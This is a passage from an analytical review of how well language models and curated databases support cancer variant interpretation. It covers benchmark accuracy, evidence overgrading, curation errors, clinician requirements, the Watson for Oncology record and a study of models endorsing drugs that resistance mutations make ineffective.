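On the patient reports, Llama did no better than chance. GPT-4o did better, recognizing 94.1% of the unknown alterations but only about half of the relevant ones. The average report listed between eight and nine relevant alterations, so GPT-4o would have missed about four per patient. Few patients have eight treatable alterations, so many of these misses would not have kept anyone from getting a drug, but the model's output did not show which ones mattered. Llama and Qwen instead labeled many unknown alterations as relevant.

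Lin and colleagues compare GPT-4o's 73% with an exercise in which 134 people correctly separated significant alterations from the rest in 86% of their answers. The comparison is rough because the human results ranged from 54% to 94% and the alterations were different.

The scores for evidence levels are very low, partly because the test questions did not name a drug. KRAS G12C in colorectal cancer has both a sensitivity grade and a resistance grade in OncoKB, so a question that leaves out the drug has two correct answers. CIViC grades each piece of evidence separately, so the same alteration in the same cancer can have a level A item from a guideline and a level D item from a laboratory study. A model that answered "A" for both would get one wrong.

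This also affects the most worrying finding, that all three models tended to assign CIViC levels that were too high, such as A for a level B item. Some of this tendency probably comes from models naming the best evidence for an alteration when the reference was a weaker study, but that doesn't explain all the errors. NTRK1 Q570* cuts the NTRK1 protein short, and nothing suggests that it activates the protein. Fusions of NTRK1 with other genes do activate it, and drugs exist for them. Llama described Q570* as activating and rated it level A, and GPT-4o rated it level B. A clinician who relied on either answer might have given a patient a drug with no target in the tumor.

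Llama also graded KRAS G12C in lung cancer as Level 3A, although the FDA had approved a drug for it well before Llama's training cut-off. A training cut-off therefore does not guarantee that a model learned what was known by then.

Asking the models again would not have exposed these mistakes. On the patient reports, each of the three models repeated its own answer more than 90% of the time for most questions. Agreement between models was more informative on these reports. When all three gave the same classification, as they did for 26% of the alterations, they were right 97% of the time. But on OncoKB's levels, unanimous answers were right only 43% of the time, and on CIViC's levels agreement did not help.

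### Gains from prompts, retrieval and newer models

Lin and colleagues then tried to improve Qwen's results. A longer prompt that described the model's role, task and output format raised its accuracy on the patient reports from 57% to 72%. A similar change lowered its accuracy from 33% to 30% on OncoKB's levels and from 25% to 17% on CIViC's. The longer prompt made Qwen more cautious. It stopped overrating unknown alterations but, much like GPT-4o, dismissed nearly half of the relevant ones. Retrieval from CIViC and a list of FDA approvals raised accuracy on the reports to 66%. The direct CIViC connection produced a larger gain, but on a different task. The testing company had done the sorting in the reports, so even a perfect search of CIViC would not always have matched it.

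The same group has since tested two open models from OpenAI on the same 10,506 alterations. In *Open-Source vs Proprietary GPT Models for Cancer Variant Interpretation*, Lin, Kao and colleagues (2026) report 77% for gpt-oss 120B and 71% for the smaller gpt-oss 20B. This is progress for hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own computers, but the larger model scored only four points above GPT-4o.

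Grading a study's evidence is difficult for a language model even when it is given the abstract. *Classifying Clinical Evidence Levels of Cancer Variants in Biomedical Literature* (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with older methods at assigning CIViC levels to abstracts. A conventional program that learned which words go with which level did best, with an F1 of 0.83. A language model apparently adds little when the task is mainly to spot phrases such as "phase III" or "cell lines".

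The best recent results come from a system that works much as the reasoning-engine argument recommends. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ClinGeX, an agent that uses the model DeepSeek-V4. Experts helped select and test its 105 "skills", small programs and instructions for tasks such as searching a database or following a guideline. Zheng and colleagues tested the agent on 78 cases about the clinical use of alterations, taken from CIViC, OncoKB and PharmGKB (a database on how inherited genes affect drug response), and checked the agent's records to make sure it had not simply looked up the reference answers.

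ClinGeX agreed with the reference in 72.3% of these cases, compared with 52.3% for the best rival system. It got every part of the answer right in 57.7%, compared with 26.9%. Overgrading also recurred in three example cases that Zheng and colleagues selected, where the two rival systems rated the evidence higher than the experts had, while ClinGeX matched the experts' ratings.

ClinGeX also helped professionals decide on molecular oncology cases. They agreed with an expert panel in 14 of 45 assessments without AI, 29 of 45 with ClinGeX, and 9 of 45 with an ordinary DeepSeek chatbot. The difference between 9 and 14 could easily be chance, but the chatbot clearly did not improve agreement as ClinGeX did.

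All of these models are older than the strongest ones now available, and a newer model may well reproduce more entries. That would weaken the case for curated sources on accuracy but not on provenance, because even if a model reproduced every entry perfectly, a clinician could not tell which of its statements were out of date.

### What models may do under this view

CIViC's *AI Editorial Policies* (version 1.0, in effect since December 2025) let contributors use AI to correct their grammar, suggest search terms, translate a foreign paper or convert data between formats. Contributors may also have AI draft a summary of a paper, but only after reading the paper themselves, and they must then check every point in the draft against it. Editors may use AI to flag suspicious entries, but a human must make the decision.

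The policy bans entries written mainly by AI, unchecked references, bulk additions without the project's approval, and the use of confidential data in AI tools. It also bars contributors from letting an AI decide what an alteration means for patients and from extending a study's findings beyond what the study shows. These rules seem sensible because models lean toward high grades, so a database full of model-graded entries would tend to make weak evidence look strong.

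One of the policy's examples shows why a valid reference is not enough. A newcomer asks ChatGPT about the alteration TP53 R175H and gets a plausible answer with invented citations. The newcomer then finds a real article that mentions TP53 and R175H, skims it, attaches it to ChatGPT's text and submits the result. The entry now cites a real article that may not support it. CIViC's editors would reject the entry if they noticed, but CIViC does not yet require contributors to declare their use of AI. It therefore depends on contributors' honesty and on editors who already had a backlog in 2022.

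CIViC also runs a chatbot that answers users' questions from its database, but it does not let a model decide what the entries should contain.

NCCN has similarly released a chat tool that answers only from its own guidelines. A hospital that uses it knows which text the answers should come from and who wrote it, but still has to find out whether the tool picks the right passage and summarizes it correctly. Jun's system invented drugs when the almanac contained none, which shows that confining a model to one source does not by itself keep it from making things up.

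### Letting a model check the curators

Models can also check a database for mistakes. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues, 2025) introduces CIViC-Fact, a test set for this task. Experts marked the sentences in 554 publications that support or contradict CIViC's claims. The team then added faulty claims that imitate curators' mistakes, such as giving a broader cancer type or recording resistance instead of sensitivity.

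To check a claim, software first picks the five passages of the cited paper that best fit it. A language model then reads the claim and the passages and chooses the label "supports," "refutes," or "not enough information."

Given passages that experts had picked, GPT-4.1 chose the right label 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 did so 72% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, reached 89% after Reisle and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the training portion of the same dataset. With passages that software had picked, it reached up to 85%. Some of its advantage probably comes from learning CIViC's conventions. The experts agreed on only 77.9% of labels, and nearly all their disagreements were about whether the evidence was sufficient, which is partly a matter of those conventions. More than half of the test claims had also been altered or generated, and these may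 follow patterns that a fine-tuned model can learn.

Reisle and colleagues ran a fine-tuned model three times on each of 1,431 real CIViC entries and flagged an entry if any answer was unexpected. In a random sample of 90 entries, experts found errors in 4 of the 14 flagged ones and 3 of the 76 others. An editor who read only the flagged entries, about 16% of the sample, would have caught four of the seven errors. With so few errors, the true share caught could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths. Of the 245 flagged entries the team could assess, 91 needed action, so most flags were false alarms.

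The models were worse at explaining their labels. GPT-4.1's explanations contained a major error in 14% of cases. One said that a study had tested ibuprofen, which only the claim mentioned. A curator can use the flag and ignore the explanation, which is roughly what CIViC's policy would require.

Summaries of abstracts cannot replace curation. Reisle and colleagues found in CIViC-Fact that 61% of CIViC's clinically relevant claims depend on results or tables that are not in the abstract.

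### Late, incomplete and sometimes wrong

The main objection to relying on curated sources is that they have serious gaps and errors of their own. In *OncoCITE*, Quidwai, Thibaud and colleagues analyzed 11,312 CIViC evidence items from 3,083 publications. The median curation delay was 31 days, but the slowest tenth took more than 21 months. Among items about drug response, 64% concerned sensitivity and 35% resistance. The imbalance may partly reflect what researchers publish, but a missing resistance entry can lead a clinician to give a drug that won't work.

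Their clearest example is GPRC5D, the target of the myeloma drug talquetamab. In 2023, a paper in *Nature Cancer* described alterations that make tumors resistant to the drug. At the end of 2024, CIViC still had no entry for the gene, so a doctor whose patient had stopped responding to talquetamab would have found nothing there.

Quidwai and colleagues built a system, also called OncoCITE, that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to read whole papers and draft entries for such gaps. It produced 69 items from ten myeloma papers that CIViC already covered. The team found no errors in them that would mislead a clinician, but with a sample this small, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 5%. The team reports that the system recovered 21 of the 25 valid CIViC items, although its paper-by-paper figures add up to 24.

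The *OncoCITE* abstract reports discrepancies in 24.2% of the curated items, or 8 of 33, and all 8 come from two papers. CIViC's curators had cited the first paper as evidence that four KRAS alterations cause resistance to melphalan, a chemotherapy drug. That paper never tested melphalan and only mentioned, in its introduction, an earlier study that had. The curators had also recorded four items on melphalan resistance from the second paper, which only counted how often certain mutations occur. They therefore made two mistakes and repeated each across four entries. Reisle and colleagues found 7 errors in 90 randomly chosen entries, about 8%, which is a better guide to CIViC as a whole, though their sample included entries still awaiting review.

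Supporters of curation can reply that these errors came to light because every entry named its paper. Anyone could open the paper and see that it had not tested melphalan. The first mistake was also mostly one of attribution, since the earlier study did report that the mutations protect myeloma cells from the drug. If a model had made the same claim from memory, a reader would have had no paper to check it against. OncoCITE also lets readers check its claims, with a word-for-word quotation attached to 65 of its 69 items. It therefore supports the case for faster curation, but not for relying on a model that answers without sources.

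Faster drafting may not shorten the delay, however. Reisle and colleagues describe expert review as the step that holds CIViC back, and a system that drafts dozens of entries a day would lengthen the review queue. A checker that flags the entries to read first addresses the shortage of review time, provided that editors still read the unflagged entries, which contained three of the seven errors.

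Relying on curated sources still has drawbacks. Quidwai and colleagues point out that OncoKB and some other databases require licenses, which smaller practices may not be able to afford. Curated sources also have no answer for some patients, such as the woman with pancreatic cancer and extra copies of KIT. A tool that reads only curated entries would have correctly reported that it found nothing for her cancer, and her doctors would still have had to search the literature for case reports.

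## The case for setting user requirements first

A tool that found case reports would have helped the doctors of the woman with extra copies of KIT, even if nobody had trusted it to choose her drug. People who want to set user requirements first argue from situations like this one that nobody can say whether a tool is trustworthy without knowing what it is for, who will use it and what harm a mistake would cause.

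Suppose a tool searches the literature for 100 patients and lists ten papers for each. The paper that should decide the treatment is on the list for 95 patients, but at the top for only 70. A specialist who reads all ten papers misses the decisive one for 5 patients, which might be acceptable. Now suppose the developer adds a feature that turns the top paper into a recommendation. The recommendation rests on the wrong paper for 30 patients, so a search that might be good enough for finding literature is not good enough for recommending treatment.

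The outcome also depends on the user. Roughly,

harm per patient = share of patients with an error × share of errors nobody catches × cost of an uncaught error

If the recommender is wrong for 30% of patients, 3% are left with an uncaught error when specialists catch nine errors in ten, and 21% when generalists catch three in ten. The harm from an error also varies. An irrelevant paper wastes a few minutes of a reader's time, while recommending imatinib for a leukemia with the ABL1 T315I mutation means the patient spends weeks on a drug that does not work.

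A user requirement puts these conditions in writing. Once a hospital has decided how often the tool may fail, it can test a requirement such as "shows a source about the patient's exact alteration among the first ten results," whereas "finds relevant papers" is too vague to test.

### What cancer doctors ask for

*Need Analysis of Clinician-Oriented Integrated Precision Oncology Decision Support Tools* (2025) is the most detailed account of what oncologists want from such tools. For the study, done at Peking University Cancer Hospital in Beijing, two observers sat in on 46 meetings where specialists discussed the treatment of 143 patients. One worked in the hospital's molecular diagnostics center, and the other was a doctoral student in medical informatics. They then interviewed 17 clinicians for about 40 minutes each, stopping when two interviews in a row added nothing new.

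| Need | Clinicians who raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Knowledge to support the choice of therapy, of any kind | 17 |
| Information on clinical trials | 14 |
| Updates from guidelines and conferences | 12 |
| Searching by biological function or by the patient's clinical state | 10 |
| Whether a patient can actually get into a trial | 9 |
| Automatic assembly of the patient's records | 8 |
| Whether a drug is affordable and insured | 5 |
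| Better search, ranked options or question answering | 5 |

These numbers are counts of the people who raised each subject, and the researchers warn against reading them as a ranking. For example, only five clinicians asked for a tool that shows prices and insurance coverage, but all 17 named affordability as one of the biggest factors in a treatment choice after the patient's medical condition. One doctor pointed out that national insurance covers osimertinib, while patients must pay for two competing EGFR inhibitors themselves.

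The interviews also show that much of the work goes beyond matching an alteration to a drug. One doctor estimated that between a quarter and a half of the hospital's patients need a clinical trial. A surgeon described printing out trials' entry criteria and comparing them line by line with the patient's condition. He starts with trials on his own ward, then looks in the rest of the hospital, Beijing, the rest of China and finally abroad.

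The clinicians complained that existing tools update late, search poorly and connect too little with molecular evidence. Hospital staff often have to enter the patient's data by hand. Most clinicians also did not know the classification systems that laboratories use in sequencing reports. An oncologist may therefore learn nothing useful from a report that correctly classifies an alteration as "tier II" under the AMP/ASCO/CAP guideline. The reports also present each piece of evidence separately, while clinicians wanted a single summary of the evidence, including where it conflicts.

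What people wanted depended on their specialty and seniority. Physicians, who see more patients with advanced cancer, asked most about trials and complex cases, and surgeons asked about the risks of surgery. Senior doctors wanted the latest research, while younger ones wanted help with drugs and case reports. A requirement written for "clinicians" in general would probably suit none of these groups very well.

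The study covered one large cancer hospital, where specialists can already ask each other for advice, so it provides little evidence about what a doctor without such colleagues would need.

### Two tasks, two kinds of accuracy

For *AI-Enhanced Sensemaking* (2024), Mastrianni, Twede and colleagues interviewed 17 genetics professionals about their work diagnosing rare diseases rather than cancer. They then held a workshop with six, who proposed tasks for an AI assistant and sketched how they would use it. A week later, five of the six commented on a clickable prototype.

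All five prioritized the same two tasks: flagging unsolved cases that a new finding might explain, and collecting what the literature reports about a gene and a specific change in it. They worried about "too much noise" in the flags, so the assistant would need high precision for that task. For the literature, they wanted to see everything, so it would need high recall. F1 weighs precision and recall equally, so a developer who optimized F1 for both tasks would probably disappoint the users on both.

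The first prototype filtered out papers whose patients did not resemble the analyst's own patient, and the analysts disliked this. One found it hard to understand a gene with some of the papers missing. Another did not trust the assistant to judge which patients were similar. Most preferred to see all the papers first and apply their own filters.

Mastrianni and colleagues contrast these wishes with the tools developers were then building, many of which analyze a whole case automatically. The professionals wanted to stay in charge of the analysis. Some also feared that they were helping to design their own replacements, and this fear may have influenced which tasks they were willing to hand over.

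### What patients and caregivers ask for

The two studies above did not consult patients, who have to live with the treatment choice. Desai, Dobes and colleagues (2026), in *Patient- and Caregiver-Informed Considerations for the Design and Implementation*, held six small group discussions in 2024 with 16 patient and caregiver advocates, five of them cancer survivors. The first groups produced seven considerations, which nine new participants then ranked and revised. Standards for transparent, safe and secure use tied for first place with designing and testing the tools together with patients and clinicians.

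Participants wanted to know when they were dealing with AI, to be able to opt out or reach a human, and to have clinicians check the output. They would think less of a doctor for relying too heavily on AI, but not for using it. Some doubted that a tool would ever take in all of a long medical history, which is a problem in oncology too.

Desai and colleagues showed participants two example tools, one that asked patients follow-up questions about a cough and one that reminded them to take their medication. The participants' answers are therefore better evidence about how to introduce a tool than about how accurate a cancer treatment recommender must be. The participants were also advocates, who may know more about health care and technology than most patients.

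### The framework of Mathes and colleagues

*Collaborative framework on responsible AI in LLM-driven CDSS for precision oncology*, by Mathes, Ferber and colleagues, gives hospitals a starting list of subjects to cover in their requirements (CDSS stands for clinical decision support system). Ten experts in oncology, AI, digital health, policy and ethics developed the list in 2024 from the literature and their own experience. Seven more experts from Cancer Core Europe, a consortium of seven cancer centers, then revised the text until everyone agreed, and the consortium's board approved it. Some members of the group also build such tools, including Ferber and Lammert, whose systems appeared earlier.

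The framework's five dimensions are medical standards, technological benefits and risks, regulation, ethics, and scientific and clinical benefit. Ten principles turn these into practical guidance.

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Data provenance and quality | A record of where patient data came from and what is missing |
| Bias and fairness | Checks for groups of patients the tool serves badly |
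| Explainability | Sources that let clinicians check a recommendation |
| Auditability | Logs of sources, outputs and times, so that staff can trace errors |
| Consent, de-identification and privacy | Meaningful consent and protection of genetic data |
| Infrastructure and cybersecurity | Audits, minimal data storage and preferably local processing |
| Continuous evaluation and monitoring | Repeated measurement in the setting where the hospital uses the tool |
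| Validation, governance and regulatory compliance | Thorough validation before clinical use, and compliance with the law |
| Human-AI collaboration | Human validation of the output in every case |
| Education and awareness | Training for clinicians, patients and researchers |

Mathes and colleagues warn that a hospital that modifies a general-purpose model, or runs one itself, can take on the duties of a "provider" under the EU's AI Act. They also warn that explanations can make users trust a system too much, and consider explanation techniques more useful for helping developers and auditors than for justifying individual decisions.

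However, most of the principles name a topic without saying what would count as failure, so they are not yet requirements in the sense used here. For monitoring, Mathes and colleagues suggest established measures such as BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are. Such a measure could rate "switch to imatinib" as close to "switch to ponatinib", although only ponatinib can help a patient with T315I. Users still have to decide which mistakes matter and choose a measure that detects them.

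The group illustrated the framework with a thought experiment about a woman whose uterine carcinosarcoma, a rare and aggressive cancer of the womb, has progressed after her first treatment. Trials often exclude patients with this cancer, and there is no standard second treatment. In the imagined workflow, staff collect her records and history and obtain her consent to molecular profiling and to the use of an LLM. A trained professional then uses the LLM to organize her data, search the literature and suggest treatments, which she and her doctors discuss.

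If there is a suitable trial, the system helps match the patient to it. Otherwise it helps find evidence for a drug approved for another use and write a request asking the insurer to pay for it. Staff document the outcome, and developers eventually use data from many such patients to improve the model.

Mathes and colleagues write that this exercise demonstrates that a system built on their principles will address all five dimensions, but it cannot, because it involved no model, output or real patient. A thought experiment can reveal a missing step, such as consent, but not that a model invents a drug when its source contains none. The last step also creates a new problem, since a model that developers keep improving is no longer the one the hospital validated. Mathes and colleagues have not yet reported any test of the framework in use.

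### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology shows what can happen when hospitals adopt a tool before deciding what they need from it. IBM began selling it in the mid-2010s, well before today's LLMs. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* (Ross and Swetlitz, 2017), a STAT investigation republished by Scientific American, reports that more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it and paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson products. In 2018 IBM put the number of hospitals at 230, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

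A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering taught Watson which treatments to prefer for which patients, though many users thought its advice came from the world's medical literature. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", then searched the literature for studies to go with its advice. It therefore combined a recommender and a literature finder that worked in different ways.

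Sujal Shah, an oncologist at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, found the journal articles helpful because they made him more confident about a chemotherapy, although the recommendation itself told him nothing new. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, noticed that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, but supported the recommendation with a study of patients whose cancer had spread there. A less experienced doctor might have taken the study as proof.

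Researchers mostly measured how often Watson agreed with a hospital's own specialists. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine such studies from China, India and South Korea. Seven of these, with 1,738 patients, reported a full breakdown:

| How Watson rated the treatment the specialists chose | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Recommended | 55% |
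| For consideration | 29% |
| Not recommended | 10% |
| Not available in Watson | 6% |

Agreement between Watson and the specialists was 84% or 55%, depending on whether "for consideration" counts as agreement. Zhou and colleagues call the agreement high, which is fair only under the broader definition. Most of the nine studies did not blind the specialists to Watson's advice or did not describe any blinding. In 2017, Ross and Swetlitz found no completed study of whether Watson improved patients' care.

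Some of the disagreement between Watson and clinicians came from economic constraints rather than medical knowledge. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites a Chinese review in which these constraints were the main reason for disagreement. In South Korea, national insurance did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. All the Beijing clinicians considered affordability when choosing a treatment, so a few interviews could have revealed this problem before anyone bought the product.

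Internal IBM slides from June and July 2017 described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" by Watson, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. The slides attributed these errors to training on a few hypothetical cases and on the preferences of a few specialists. STAT reported no deaths. IBM replied that it had improved the product with 11 software releases in the previous year, and Fortune (2018) quotes its objection that STAT's report was neither accurate nor timely. Becker's and Fortune both summarize the STAT report, so they do not independently confirm the slides.

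MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62.1 million on another Watson AI system that it later abandoned, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). IBM says this work was separate from Watson for Oncology, so its failure is not evidence about the product hospitals bought.

MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions* argues that most criticism of Watson was a reaction to IBM's overly optimistic claims rather than to any particular flaw in the technology, and that the data Watson needed for training was scarce. The slides do describe a flaw in the training. But exaggerated claims do the most damage when buyers have no requirements to compare them with. According to the slides, a doctor at Jupiter told IBM, "We bought it for marketing." Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen compared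 Watson's advice with its own oncologists' choices, found agreement in about 33% of cases, and dropped the project. That figure does not show who was right, but it was enough for the hospital to conclude that the tool did not suit its practice.

### Can users specify a general tool in advance?

A language model can attempt almost any question, so people will always use it for more than a list of requirements covers. Users may also not know what to ask for. Mastrianni and colleagues note that experts struggle to imagine uses for AI when they don't understand its abilities, and tend to propose familiar things such as chatbots and alerts. The team therefore explained what current models could and could not do before asking for ideas.

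Advocates of requirements can reply that a hospital has to specify a task rather than a model. For example, it can define what a literature search for a tumor board must deliver without listing everything the underlying model can do. But a doctor could still ask the search tool which drug to prescribe, so the requirements would also have to state how the tool should respond to questions outside its task.

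A second objection is that people discover what they need by using a tool. Nobody knew how much the genetics professionals would dislike the filter until they saw it, for example, but they saw it in a prototype, before the tool had affected any patient. Requirements can change in the same way after launch. The Beijing researchers suggest that a group of specialists review the list periodically and sort it into what a tool must, should, could and won't have. Hospitals will need such reviews, because the Beijing interviews ended in 2024 and the models have changed a great deal since.

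The most serious objection is that waiting also harms patients. In 2017 a hospital in Mongolia's capital had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson program at a Thai hospital whose company owned most of the Mongolian one, called the tool incredibly beneficial there. S.P. Somashekhar, an oncologist at Manipal Hospitals in India, said his tumor board could not get to five cases for every one it discussed. Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM, rejected the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling Watson, pointing out that nobody has run a randomized trial of parachutes for paratroopers.

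The comparison with parachutes does not work well. A paratrooper without a parachute almost certainly dies, and everyone can see whether a parachute opened. A cancer patient may do well or badly on either of two drugs, so one doctor can't tell from a few patients whether the advice was good. Norden also wrote the internal slides containing customers' complaints about inaccurate recommendations, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

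Doctors at the Mongolian hospital accepted nearly every suggestion, so they would catch almost none of the errors, and by the formula above this is where a mistake does the most harm. But the alternative there was treatment by generalists with little or no cancer training, and a tool could be worse than a tumor board and still better than those generalists. The requirement for this hospital should therefore compare the tool with the care its patients would otherwise get. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for Watson.

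A hospital can also shorten the wait by introducing a model in stages. It might first let the model find papers for specialists who read them anyway, then let it draft summaries of the evidence, and later let it suggest treatments. Each stage helps some patients and shows the staff which requirements they forgot. But the early stages need someone who can recognize a bad paper or a wrong summary. The Mongolian hospital had no such person and would have had to find one elsewhere, for example an oncologist abroad who reviews the suggestions before the local doctors act on them.

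## Do models read the specific mutation?

A hospital that plans to use a model to suggest treatments needs to know whether the suggestions depend on the exact alteration or only on the gene. A model that has only learned to pair ABL1 with imatinib can still have high average accuracy, because exceptions such as T315I are a small share of cases.

For their test, Ashrafi and Daneshjou collected 1,464 database entries, each stating that a particular alteration makes a particular drug fail in a particular cancer. The entries came from the Jackson Laboratory's Clinical Knowledgebase (JAX-CKB, 998), CIViC (312), the Cancer Genome Interpreter (113), OncoKB (21) and the Molecular Oncology Almanac (20). They then proposed these drugs to AI models as treatments. By the databases' standard, a model should reject every one.

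### The question and the four answers

The prompt described a 62-year-old patient with metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread). It named the alteration and the drug the tumor board was considering, and asked whether the drug was "clinically actionable for this patient's specific alteration". It also told the model to judge the evidence for that alteration, "not the gene in general". This reminder makes the test fairly lenient, since a busy clinician would not usually include it.

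The model had to choose between "strongly recommend", "consider", "insufficient evidence" and "do not recommend". Ashrafi and Daneshjou counted either of the first two as an endorsement. They also asked the same question about drug-sensitive controls, entries stating that an alteration makes a tumor respond to the drug. CIViC supplied 418 of these, and the prompt did not indicate which kind of entry a question was based on.

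Nine models answered the CIViC questions between August 31 and September 2, 2026, and GPT-5 answered them on October 11. Fewer models answered the questions from the other databases.

### Why the failure rate misleads

On CIViC's resistance cases, the ten models endorsed the drug between 21.8% and 81.4% of the time. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, had the highest rate, but it also endorsed 82.3% of the controls, where the alteration makes the drug work. Its failure rate therefore mostly measures how readily it agrees.

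A low failure rate can also mislead, since a model that rejected every drug would score 0% and be useless. MedGemma 4B, a small open model trained further on medical text, endorsed the drug in only 34.6% of the resistance cases. But it also answered "insufficient evidence" to half of the questions, including 40% of the controls.

What a hospital wants to know is how far a model separates drugs that should work from drugs that should not, which researchers call discrimination. Ashrafi and Daneshjou measure it by sorting the cases into groups that share a gene and an evidence level. Within each group they subtract the endorsement rate for resistance cases from the rate for controls. They then average the groups, giving more weight to those with more resistance cases:

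matched difference = Σ n × (S − R) / Σ n

Here *n* is the number of resistance cases in a group, and *S* and *R* are the shares of controls and resistance cases that the model endorsed. Suppose one group has 10 resistance cases, and the model endorses 75% of the controls and 30% of the resistance cases, a difference of 45 points. A second group has 30 resistance cases, and the model endorses 60% of the controls and 50% of the resistance cases, a difference of 10 points. The matched difference is (10 × 45 + 30 × 10) / 40, or about 19 points. A model that ignores the alteration scores about zero, however many cases it endorses.

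Matching on the gene matters because a model could otherwise score well by approving drugs for famous genes and rejecting them for obscure ones. MedGemma scored 23.0 points with matching on evidence level alone but only 4.1 with matching on the gene as well, so most of its apparent skill came from telling genes apart.

| Model | Resistance cases endorsed | Resistance cases strongly recommended | Controls endorsed | Matched difference (points) |
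|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.7% | 4.5% | 70.1% | +39.7 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8% | 11.9% | 68.2% | +38.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.5% | 20.8% | 69.4% | +35.9 |
| o4-mini | 21.8% | 13.8% | 61.7% | +29.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.6% | 22.8% | 79.4% | +23.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.3% | 8.0% | 71.1% | +21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 5.8% | 79.9% | +16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.4% | 15.4% | 86.8% | +5.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 34.6% | 26.3% | 58.9% | +4.1 |
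| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.4% | 19.2% | 82.3% | −2.1 |

The margin of error includes zero for the bottom three models, so there is no good evidence that they used the alteration. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 clearly used it, but each still endorsed more than a fifth of the drugs that CIViC lists as ineffective.

Newer models generally did better. GPT-5 nearly matched Claude Opus 5, but the other OpenAI models in the table tended to do worse than Anthropic's and Google's.

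A model can discriminate better without being safer. GPT-5 separated the two kinds of cases more than twice as well as GPT-4o, but it was also about twice as likely to strongly recommend a drug that should fail. When GPT-4o endorsed the wrong drug, it usually hedged with "consider". A specialist might disregard a hedged suggestion, but a generalist could act on a strong recommendation that is wrong.

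### When the answer key is wrong

These scores depend on the database entries being right and on the researchers having extracted them correctly. Their first automatic extraction wrongly listed ponatinib as a drug to avoid for ABL1 T315I. The isoleucine in T315I is bulky and gets in the way of drugs that bind at that site. Mihaylova (2026) explains in *Chronic Myeloid Leukemia Beyond BCR::ABL1 Inhibition* that chemists designed ponatinib to fit past it. The FDA label, *ICLUSIG (ponatinib) tablets, for oral use*, lists T315I-positive chronic myeloid leukemia as an approved use.

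The false entry probably began as a true statement about a different situation. A leukemia can carry T315I and a second alteration on the same copy of the gene, which is called a compound mutation. *Ponatinib plus asciminib in myeloid blast-phase CML* (Hu, Ma and He, 2026) describes a patient with T315I and Y253H. Routine sequencing found both but could not show whether they were on the same copy. Sequencing longer stretches of DNA produced 1,520 reads with both alterations and none with T315I alone. In laboratory models, this compound mutation resists ponatinib, although T315I alone does not. If software processes an entry about such a case and keeps "T315I", "ponatinib" and "resistant" but drops "compound", it produces the false entry.

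Scoring against that entry penalizes a model for recommending ponatinib to our leukemia patient and rewards it for rejecting ponatinib, the one drug designed for the patient's alteration. The same thing happened with olaparib, a drug for tumors with BRCA1 alterations. The Molecular Oncology Almanac notes that *secondary* BRCA1 alterations may cause resistance to this type of drug, and the extraction turned this into a warning against olaparib for BRCA1 alterations in general.

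Ashrafi and Daneshjou therefore removed every resistance entry that named only a gene or whose description contained a qualifier such as "secondary", "acquired", "compound" or "reversion". This cut the almanac's resistance cases from 88 to 20, the Cancer Genome Interpreter's from 226 to 113 and JAX-CKB's from 1,731 to 998. CIViC lost none because its entries concern specific alterations, which is a good reason to trust the CIViC results most.

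The filter matches patterns in the text, and no oncologist has checked the entries that passed it, so some of the remaining "failures" may be correct answers. Ashrafi and Daneshjou released a random sample of 50 cases for clinicians to judge, but had no verdicts in time for the paper.

### When the databases disagree

Even a correctly extracted entry reflects only one database. Wagner, Walsh and colleagues (2020) combined six knowledge bases, including CIViC, OncoKB and JAX-CKB, in *A harmonized meta-knowledgebase of clinical interpretations of somatic genomic variants in cancer*. Of 3,439 different alterations, 76.6% appeared in only one knowledge base.

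Some of this comes from naming. Wagner and colleagues traced one small insertion in the gene ERBB2 that the literature describes in at least three ways, each of which looks like a different alteration. But the databases also disagreed about treatment. At that time, OncoKB listed activating ERBB2 alterations as predicting response to the drug neratinib in lung cancer, while JAX-CKB listed this particular insertion as predicting resistance to neratinib in the same cancer. Whether a model was right to endorse neratinib would have depended on which database was used to check it.

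The databases also require different amounts of evidence before calling an alteration resistant. When OncoKB added ROS1 G2023R as R2 for lung cancer, *Data Release v4.22* (2024) cited patients whose tumors had resisted the drugs crizotinib and lorlatinib, along with laboratory data. Genomenon, which hosts JAX-CKB, counts laboratory data as actionable evidence. In the resistance study, 87.2% of JAX-CKB's resistance cases had only preclinical support, so many may rest only on experiments in cells or animals.

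Scores varied widely by database. GPT-4.1 endorsed 35.3% of CIViC's resistance cases but only one of OncoKB's 21. o4-mini endorsed 21.8% of CIViC's resistance cases but 1.8% of the Cancer Genome Interpreter's, and Claude Opus 5 endorsed 23.7% and 6.2%. Part of o4-mini's drop is not specific to resistance, because it also endorsed far fewer of the Interpreter's controls than of CIViC's (29.5% against 61.7%). On JAX-CKB's weakly supported cases, none of the three models tested showed measurable discrimination.

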